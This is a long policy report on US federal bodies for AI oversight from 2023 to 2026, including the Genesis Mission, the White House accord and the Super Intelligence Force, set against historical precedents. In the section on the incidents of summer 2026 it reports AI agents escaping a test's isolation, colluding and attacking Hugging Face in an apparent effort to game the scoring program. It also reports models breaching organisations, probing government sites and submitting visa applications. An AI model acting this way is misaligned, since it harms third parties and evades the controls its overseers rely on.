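The board could only judge dangers it knew about, so technical teams would have to report to it in three situations:

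- at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter
- whenever effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts gains in efficiency, had grown by a set factor
- whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones

AI companies had already set thresholds of the second kind for their own testing. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI retested its models after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after each fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after each sixfold increase.

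For urgent warnings, she suggests adapting CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also suggests a separate channel for staff who disagree with a decision. A representative would protect their anonymity, and the project would have to resolve their complaints instead of merely recording them.

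The Manhattan Project had little of this, as the fate of Szilard's petition showed. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes would have given the project's scientists a formal way to be heard, though it might not have changed the outcome.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to establish the board's authority by law, because a president who appointed a similar board by order could also overrule or dismiss it. But a president who feared that China was about to reach AGI first would have a strong reason to oppose such a law, and that is when the board would matter most.

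### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research, not to build AGI, and the order does not use the term "AGI".

The Energy Department inherited laboratories that began under the Manhattan District, and the Genesis Mission order mentions this history. The energy secretary runs the mission within the department and can appoint a senior official to manage it day to day. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact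 of American research.

The mission's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared computing system for researchers. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud services with scientific data that the government has collected over decades. Researchers would use the data to train AI models for particular fields, such as biology or materials. AI agents would then help test hypotheses and plan experiments, some of which robotic laboratories could carry out.

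The order gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges of national importance |
| 90 days (22 February 2026) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days (24 March 2026) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days (22 July 2026) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
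| 270 days (21 August 2026) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

The challenges had to cover fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The list is far broader than Groves's single goal, and success in one field would not show that the whole mission had worked.

The mission's legal basis is thin. Trump relied on his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and named no specific statute. The order repeatedly makes the work subject to existing law and to funding from Congress. It gives the Energy Department no new power to command AI companies, which take part through research agreements and partnerships. A later president could revoke the order, although the laboratories and their computers would remain.

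On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The government had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The total is roughly a sixth of what the Manhattan Project cost in 2025 dollars. If all the money went to those projects, they would average about $18 million each, whereas most of the Manhattan Project's money went to a few enormous plants.

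Kratsios also released a report that day urging the government to direct more research money to individual scientists and AI-ready systems, and less to universities. Following that advice would reduce the reliance on universities that grew out of Bush's wartime research office. That could affect American science more than the projects themselves would.

Japan was the mission's first foreign partner, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek, citing the news agency UPI. The site reported a budget of $1 billion, half of it from the Japanese government. That figure may cover only the joint work with Japan, since it is far below the sum Kratsios announced. The site said that Japan would also contribute expertise in quantum technology, nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and hoped to gain access to American data and technology in return. The order encourages such partnerships by directing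 the science adviser to seek opportunities to work with other countries.

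## Federal oversight of AI, 2023–2026

The Genesis Mission applies AI to science but does not supervise the companies that develop AI. Since 2023 two presidents have created several smaller bodies and reached agreements to deal with those companies. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law allowing any of these bodies to license, inspect or fine an AI developer.

### An institute with three names

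President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That week his administration announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau whose director chaired the Uranium Committee in 1939. The institute was to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. Congress did not establish it by statute but let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in 2024.

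The institute could test a model only if the developer agreed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. Biden's order had separately used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

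The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It still relied on voluntary agreements. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that the center has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The firm expects Congress to ask whether recent changes in the center's leadership and staff have weakened it.

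### Voluntary access before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure could use the model to strengthen their defences early.

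The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model good at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking could therefore fall outside the framework.

The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It provided no new money, but told officials to look for existing grant programmes with funds to spare for AI tools that detect such flaws. According to WilmerHale, staffing and budget cuts had left CISA poorly placed to take on more work.

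Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. A developer that refuses access does not break any rule in the order.

Within days, a national security memorandum directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

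### The incidents of summer 2026

The most serious incident occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

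On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

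By then some developers were asking for rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for external evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, backed him.

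The companies had commercial reasons to prefer a law to a private agreement. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A statute could apply the same limits to every developer and protect those that complied. These commercial reasons do not make the companies' safety concern insincere, especially since OpenAI had just stopped profitable work because of it.

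Trump blamed "negative forces" for the alarm and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, according to Hindustan Times in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. His administration still responded to the incidents. The incidents came after the June order, so they cannot explain it, but they probably explain much of what happened in the autumn. The agreement Trump signed with the companies in September specifically covers models that hack into systems in ways their developers did not intend.

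### The accord with six companies

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) lists the four layers of control it asks for:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from entering outside systems in unintended ways
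- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and the approach "self-policing". The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in legislation over time. Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, in July and September 2023, but the accord is more specific, with an outside auditor and a board committee.

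A company that breaks the accord could still face legal action. Arnold & Porter point out that if a company claims to follow the commitments and doesn't, the government or private plaintiffs could sue it for deceiving its customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if a listed company misled investors. Because these remedies are for false statements, a company that openly left the accord would be much harder to penalize.

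The signatories first set dates on 3 December, when they met administration officials. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They committed to adopting minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The White House statement mentioned no penalty for missing the dates it set.

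### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

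David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part in the Force without being members. The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The White House released few details at first, so the charter is known mainly from press reports. According to these reports, the Force will examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. The charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards to the government. The final report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

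The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of AI risk. According to a White House account of the meeting, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

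They divided up some practical work. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a group on the accord. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification.

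It is unclear what they could do about a late notice. The Force has no powers of its own, but some of its members have considerable powers in their regular jobs. Ferguson's FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and an official told Reuters in September that the commission was already investigating the industry. Kupor said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and enforce the law.

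Clayton, who once ran the SEC, has cited the risk-management systems of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models. Both agencies have statutory power to demand records and punish violations, so copying their methods would require more than a task force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

### New names and new authority

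Some of the autumn's changes were mainly to wording. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. It imposes no duties on private companies and contains no penalties. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, because the order uses the definition of AI that Congress had already passed.

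The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition and say whether it should replace the existing one. Many laws on research and standards depend on the existing definition, so narrowing or broadening it could change what they cover. Only Congress can adopt a new definition. The order did not require the adviser to publish his proposal, and no text appears to have become public by early December.

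The name of the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office may suggest more power over private AI developers than the office has. The Defense Department can set conditions for the AI it buys and decide how soldiers use it, but it would need authority from Congress to regulate models that companies sell to everyone else.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force changes how prosecutors work together. A memorandum of 13 October created it, and the department announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and write guidance on prosecutions. It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges. But it cannot add offences, and Congress had already made the underlying conduct illegal.

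It also takes over the work of an AI task force that the department announced in January 2026. That task force, one of the federal government's few dedicated AI bodies, came out of a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), and was set up to limit state regulation by challenging state AI laws in court.

| Body or agreement | Legal instrument | Money | Power over developers |
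|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (2023) and its successors | Commerce Department decision | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Tests by agreement |
| Pre-release access (June 2026) | Executive order | No new money | Voluntary access |
| National security memorandum (June 2026) | Presidential memorandum | No appropriation of its own | Instructs agencies |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Signed agreement | Companies pay their own costs | Voluntary commitments |
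| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Presidential announcement and charter | No budget announced | None of its own |
| Justice Department task force (October 2026) | Department memorandum | No budget announced | Existing criminal and civil law |

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. WilmerHale counts 256 Democrats in the new House and 55 in the Senate, excluding a few races. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. House Democrats had already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, but a company could decline that request more easily than a subpoena.

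Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. That is at least 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate than WilmerHale's count gives the Democrats.

Observers disagree about how soon Congress will pass comprehensive AI legislation. Shakeel Hashim, who writes about AI policy, predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Congress would pass a strong bill in the first months of 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought that the defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign the bill. According to the National Law Review, comprehensive legislation may not pass before the 2028 election unless a major incident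 occurs. This second view is safer for now, because Hashim wrote the morning after the vote and his forecast depends on Trump, who had just chosen voluntary commitments over regulation.

Congress could attach AI provisions to an annual spending or defence bill that the president is reluctant to veto, instead of passing a standalone bill. It used this approach in 1915, when it created the aeronautics committee through a naval appropriations bill.

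The leading bipartisan proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Much like the accord, it includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, but it would put them into law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. A bill that has not passed by early January expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

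### Proposals for a permanent agency

These bills would mostly give work to existing offices, but other proposals would create a new institution. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Department of AI. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed an agency modeled on nuclear regulation, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a commission. Congress would have to pass a law to create any of them.

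Whether a new agency is a department or a commission affects who would control it. A department has a single secretary, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at any time. A department can act quickly and has a voice in the cabinet, but a president who opposed regulation could appoint a secretary who also opposed it. A commission's policy tends to change more slowly, because its members usually serve staggered terms.

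Under the nuclear model, a company cannot build or run a reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed it, and the company has to show that the reactor will be safe. The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant and can fine the owner or order a shutdown. An AI agency with similar powers could require a licence before a company trained or released a frontier model. The June order explicitly does not authorise such a requirement.

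Some Democrats have instead suggested a federal charter like a bank's. Bank examiners continuously supervise the whole institution and its controls, without approving each loan. An AI charter would avoid a separate licensing decision for every new model, which could matter when companies release several a year. It would also give the agency less chance to stop a particular model before release.

### Whether the NRC held back nuclear power

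Opponents of using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model for AI oversight say that it stifled the nuclear industry. Trump made the same criticism of the commission in a May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The order required the commission to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months.

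Safety regulators may be too cautious because the public blames them for accidents but rarely for power stations that nobody built. In 1974 Congress separated nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power, which removed one problem but left the NRC with little reason to consider the harm caused by delay. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

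The counterargument is that most of the decline in reactor construction had other causes. Utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. More recently, the NRC has licensed reactors that companies chose not to build. In 2012 it approved two reactors in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The owners abandoned the South Carolina pair in 2017 after costs soared and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The Georgia pair opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion.

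This reply is a strong answer to the claim that the NRC alone caused nuclear power's decline, but a weaker one to the claim that regulation worsened the industry's existing problems, because new safety requirements after 1979 forced builders to change plants already under construction. For AI, delay is the more serious worry. An 18-month review would be fast for a reactor that runs for 60 years, but a frontier model might be obsolete before the review ended. An AI regulator would need much shorter deadlines, or would have to examine companies instead of individual models.

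### What the Supreme Court has left of independent commissions

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress has since relied on its power to protect members of some commissions from dismissal. In 1946, it used the FTC law's wording on removal for the Atomic Energy Commission.

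The Court has since narrowed that protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it ruled that Congress could not give it to the single director of an agency with significant executive power. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let Trump keep two members of labour and employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. It suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case because of its structure and history, an argument that a new AI commission could hardly use. In December 2025 the justices heard arguments in *Trump v. Slaughter* on whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

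In June 2025 President Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said that Trump had acted without cause. It would be unwise to rely on fixed terms to keep an AI commission independent.

Congress could still make a commission harder to control by requiring members from both parties, Senate confirmation, public reasons for decisions and regular reports to Congress. It could also write the commission's main duties into the statute so that a new commissioner could not drop them. These measures would not stop a president from removing members who disagree with him, but they would make the change more visible and give courts something to enforce.

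Two Supreme Court decisions have made the wording of a statute more important. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An AI regulator with a vague mandate could be responsible for an industry it has no clear power to control, as Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover was with radio in 1926.

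Congress can still give agencies broad standards to apply, however. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission too much discretion over a telephone subsidy. An AI agency might also have to bring some of its penalty cases in ordinary courts, because *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury when the SEC seeks fines. A law that clearly stated which models it covered, what tests they had to pass and who could stop a release would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that told a commission to keep AI safe.

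## Which conditions produced new institutions

People who expect Congress to create an AI regulator often assume that Washington builds a new institution whenever a technological breakthrough is near. Eight earlier episodes and the AI bodies set up since 2023 allow a rough test of that assumption.

| Episode | Evidence of nearness | Rival or harm | Who held the technology | Legal instrument | Time from warning to funded body |
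|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Aircraft had flown since 1903 | European laboratories, then the war | Inventors and manufacturers | Statute, 1915 | Nearly 4 years, from the 1911 laboratory plan to NACA |
| Radio | Commercial stations since 1920 | Interference | Broadcasters and manufacturers | Statute, 1927 | About 4 years, from Hoover's first court defeat to the Radio Commission |
| Atomic bomb | Calculations | Germany | Nobody | Presidential approval, Army order | 3 years, from Einstein's letter to the Manhattan District |
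| Atomic Energy Commission | Bombs dropped in 1945 | Fear of an arms race | The Army | Statute, 1946 | Nearly 17 months, from Hiroshima to the commission's takeover |
| Sputnik | A satellite in orbit | Soviet Union | Soviet government; US armed services | Directive, then statute (ARPA); statute (NASA) | 4 months to ARPA and 12 to NASA, from the launch |
| Recombinant DNA | Working experiments by 1973 | Possible infections | University scientists, many with NIH grants | NIH's existing powers | 10 weeks, from Berg's letter to the NIH committee; never a regulator |
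| Missile defence | Weak | Soviet missiles | Nobody | Presidential and department directives | About a year, from Reagan's speech to the SDIO |
| Covid vaccines | Earlier work on related viruses; trials from March 2020 | The pandemic | Companies and NIH | Agreement between departments | 4 months, from the genetic sequence to Warp Speed |
| AI | Models in wide use; date of AGI disputed | China; the incidents of 2026 | Private companies | Executive orders, department decisions, voluntary agreements | 11 months, from ChatGPT to the AI Safety Institute, which had money in 2024; no regulator by December 2026 |

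### How the starting point changes the answer

How long the Manhattan District took to create depends on the starting point. The Army established it eight years after Szilard's 1934 patent, three years and eleven days after Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt, about thirteen months after the MAUD draft reached Bush in July 1941, and eight months after Pearl Harbor.

How quickly the government appears to have responded also depends on which institution is used as the end point. The response was quick if any funded body counts, since the Uranium Committee received its first money about six months after Einstein's letter, but that committee had no means of building a bomb.

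The response to Sputnik was even faster if measured from the launch. McElroy founded ARPA 126 days after it, Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA after 298 days, and NASA opened after 362. But ARPA took 26 months and NASA 34 if measured from the intelligence estimate of December 1955, and both took about twelve years if measured from Project RAND's satellite study of 1946.

A writer can therefore make Washington look fast by starting with MAUD and Sputnik, or slow by starting with Einstein and RAND. The shorter intervals depend on hindsight, because they start from the warning that finally prompted action. The longer intervals are a better guide for someone warning the government today, because they include the years when officials did little.

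For AI, too, the length of the delay depends on the event it is measured from. The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Measured from Allen and Chan's 2017 study, however, even the institute took about six years.

### Nearness was neither necessary nor sufficient

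A condition is necessary if no institution appears without it, and sufficient if an institution always appears with it.

A technology did not have to be close to working for the government to create an institution for it. Even Reagan did not expect a working missile shield soon, but the Pentagon opened an office to develop one and Congress funded it.

A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that this office mostly did research, which requires less confidence than building factories. But that distinction narrows the claim from new institutions in general to large building projects, and it would be odd to leave out an office that spent roughly $30 billion.

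Recombinant DNA is a less clear test of whether a technology's nearness was enough to produce a new institution. NIH set up an advisory committee ten weeks after Berg's letter. That was a modest new body, not the regulator that many people expected in 1977, even though biologists had been moving genes between species for years.

Satellites are a cleaner counterexample. Two years of warnings that a launch was near had produced only a navy science project before October 1957.

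How close a technology seems to completion may affect how much money a government will risk on it, and how quickly, more than whether the government creates a new institution. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed were all crash programmes, and each began after specialists had told the government that the work could be finished by a specific date. Missile defence never had such a date. Three cases are thin evidence, though, and the pattern is partly common sense, because few officials would pay for factories to make something they thought impossible.

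### What else the episodes have in common

Every episode involved a rival or a harm, but these also existed for years without leading to a new institution. American aviators began pointing to European laboratories in 1911 but did not get a committee until 1915. Fear of a German bomb led only to small grants for two years. Pressure led to action when it became more intense or harder to ignore, as when the First World War began or radio interference spread to every city.

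A trusted adviser made the most difference when few people could judge the evidence. Roosevelt could not check the MAUD calculations, so it mattered that Bush had commissioned scientific reviews and could see him in person. Radio regulation did not depend on such an adviser, because anyone with a receiver could hear the interference. An adviser's report was not essential for missile defence either, since Reagan announced it before the main technical reviews. Berg's committee had influence at NIH, the agency that acted, rather than at the White House.

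Most of the new bodies grew out of old ones. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) observes that new agencies usually combine existing staff, money and functions. NASA took over NACA's laboratories, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan District's plants. But an existing body can also make a new one seem unnecessary. Congress could leave recombinant DNA alone partly because NIH already had rules and could punish the researchers it funded for breaking them.

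New federal institutions built technology when it needed public money and regulated it when companies could fund it themselves. No private company would have paid for Oak Ridge or a moon landing, because the government was the only customer. Broadcasters paid for their own stations but needed a federal authority to assign wavelengths. Vaccines fall in between. Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal money but had a federal order for the doses.

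### Windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments act on some problems and leave others alone. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, draws on 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people involved in federal health and transportation policy, and on 23 case studies, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams: problems competing for attention, proposed solutions, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the streams come together, and people who already have a solution can then get it adopted. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adds that these windows tend to be short.

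Kingdon's theory of policy windows describes 1957 well, since Killian and the supporters of federal aid to schools already had their proposals when Sputnik was launched. It also explains why Walcott could get a committee in 1915 with arguments that had failed in 1911. Its weakness is that a window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed. Kingdon was also studying how subjects reach the government's agenda, which comes before creating an agency.

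Thomas Birkland made one part of the theory more precise by defining a potential focusing event. As DeLeo and colleagues summarise his definition, such an event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals possible harm to an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to student notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he coded congressional testimony by the speaker's tone and affiliation, among other things.

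He called these events "potential" because many disasters change nothing, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will lead to change. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract as much attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that repeated experience of the same problem is more effective.

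Sputnik fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but the decision to build the bomb does not, because Roosevelt made it in secret. A focusing event can therefore help create an institution, but a president with secret evidence and emergency funds can create one without such an event.

Covid does not fit the definition neatly either. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it spread worldwide over several weeks and officials knew about it before most of the public did. They compared disease outbreaks with entries in the *Congressional Record* and stories in the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and found that Covid had by far the largest effect on attention. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020, which funded tests, treatment and economic relief but did not reorganise the government to prevent the next pandemic.

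### Who creates agencies, and how well

Howell and Lewis studied when presidents create agencies without Congress. They took 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995 from the government's official manual and found that more than half began without an ordinary law. Department heads created 172 by their own orders, presidents created 43 by executive order, and 30 came from reorganisation plans that took effect unless Congress objected. Statutes created the other 180.

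Agencies that Congress created were generally stronger. They had lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 8.8 years for those created by executive order, although many still existed when the data ended. Nearly a third of the statutory agencies had leaders with fixed terms. None of the agencies created by executive or department order did, so a president could replace their leaders more easily.

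Presidents acted alone more often when members of Congress were further apart ideologically. The probability that a new agency was created by executive action was 10 or 18 per cent higher, depending on the measure, when Congress was fairly divided than when it was fairly united. War had a larger effect, adding up to 2.5 such agencies a year.

A president who acts alone can also put pressure on Congress. Congressional Republicans opposed the Peace Corps, the programme that sends American volunteers abroad, so Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961. By the time Congress considered a law for it, the Peace Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. ARPA had a similar advantage in 1958, because Eisenhower and McElroy had already committed to it when Congress considered its legal authority.

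Presidents were less likely to create agencies on their own when the opposing party controlled Congress, probably because such a Congress is less willing to fund them. This result is less certain, because it disappeared when Howell and Lewis counted agencies per year. The Regulatory Review's *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* (2017) disputes the common view among legal scholars that divided government also leads Congress to give new agencies more independence from the president.

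Even when Congress and the president agree to create a body, they may design it badly. In *Flawed by Design*, Zegart studied the origins of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council in the late 1940s, and found that officials in existing departments weakened the new bodies to protect their own work. The Navy's opposition severely weakened the Joint Chiefs from the start, and four departments helped deny the CIA the legal authority it needed. Only the National Security Council overcame its early handicaps, because later presidents used loopholes in the law to rebuild its staff.

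Amy Zegart chose to study three security agencies with powerful rivals, so her findings may not apply to every new institution. ARPA also faced opposition from the armed services, but they failed to stop it because President Eisenhower backed Defense Secretary Neil McElroy. The Federal Radio Commission took over questions that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had wanted Congress to settle.

### The proposals that people forget

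All of these comparisons have a selection problem, because proposals that failed in committee are easier to forget than the Manhattan Project or NASA, even if the technology was just as close to being built and the rival just as frightening.

Suppose a hundred technologies seemed both near and dangerous, and Congress created an agency for ten of them. A historian who studied only those ten would find that every one had seemed near and dangerous. It would seem that such technologies reliably lead to new agencies, although only one in ten did.

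Howell and Lewis faced this difficulty even with 425 cases. In comparing executive and statutory agencies, they assumed that the agencies created resemble the agencies proposed, and they ran further models because this assumption may be wrong. They could also have missed short-lived bodies, since new agencies sometimes took three years to appear in the manual they used as their source. Operation Warp Speed lasted less than twenty months and might not have appeared in it.

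Research on AI adds another selection effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works, all of which draw on nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI. This collection shows how scholars use the nuclear precedent, but not whether another precedent would have been a better guide.

Failures within the remembered episodes partly reduce the selection bias. Taft's aviation commission, the satellite proposals before 1957 and the DNA bills of 1977 and 1978 all had informed supporters who did not get what they wanted at the time. These failures are still a biased sample, because historians recorded them as part of a larger story. A proper test would also need technologies that became important without getting a federal agency, such as personal computers and social media. Without those cases, the nine episodes can disprove a universal rule, but we cannot use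 them to estimate the odds of a new institution for AI.

### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026

Companies already sell AI models, so a regulator could act on the incidents of 2026 without any forecast, as Congress did with radio. A crash programme to build AGI would depend on a forecast of when AGI could be built, and specialists still disagree widely about that.

With AI, the government faces both a rival, China, and a visible harm, AI agents that break into other companies' systems. Fear of China favours building faster. Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. The break-ins, however, are an argument for controls. In 1941, fear of a German bomb gave Roosevelt a reason to build and little reason to restrain anyone.

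Public concern about AI and data centres is strong, but people worry about different things. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that local votes against data centres mainly reflected electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Congress could respond to those complaints without regulating AI models. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data-centre costs.

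Four in five Americans favour keeping AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin is campaigning for such rules, and agreement in a poll does not show how strongly people would press Congress for them.

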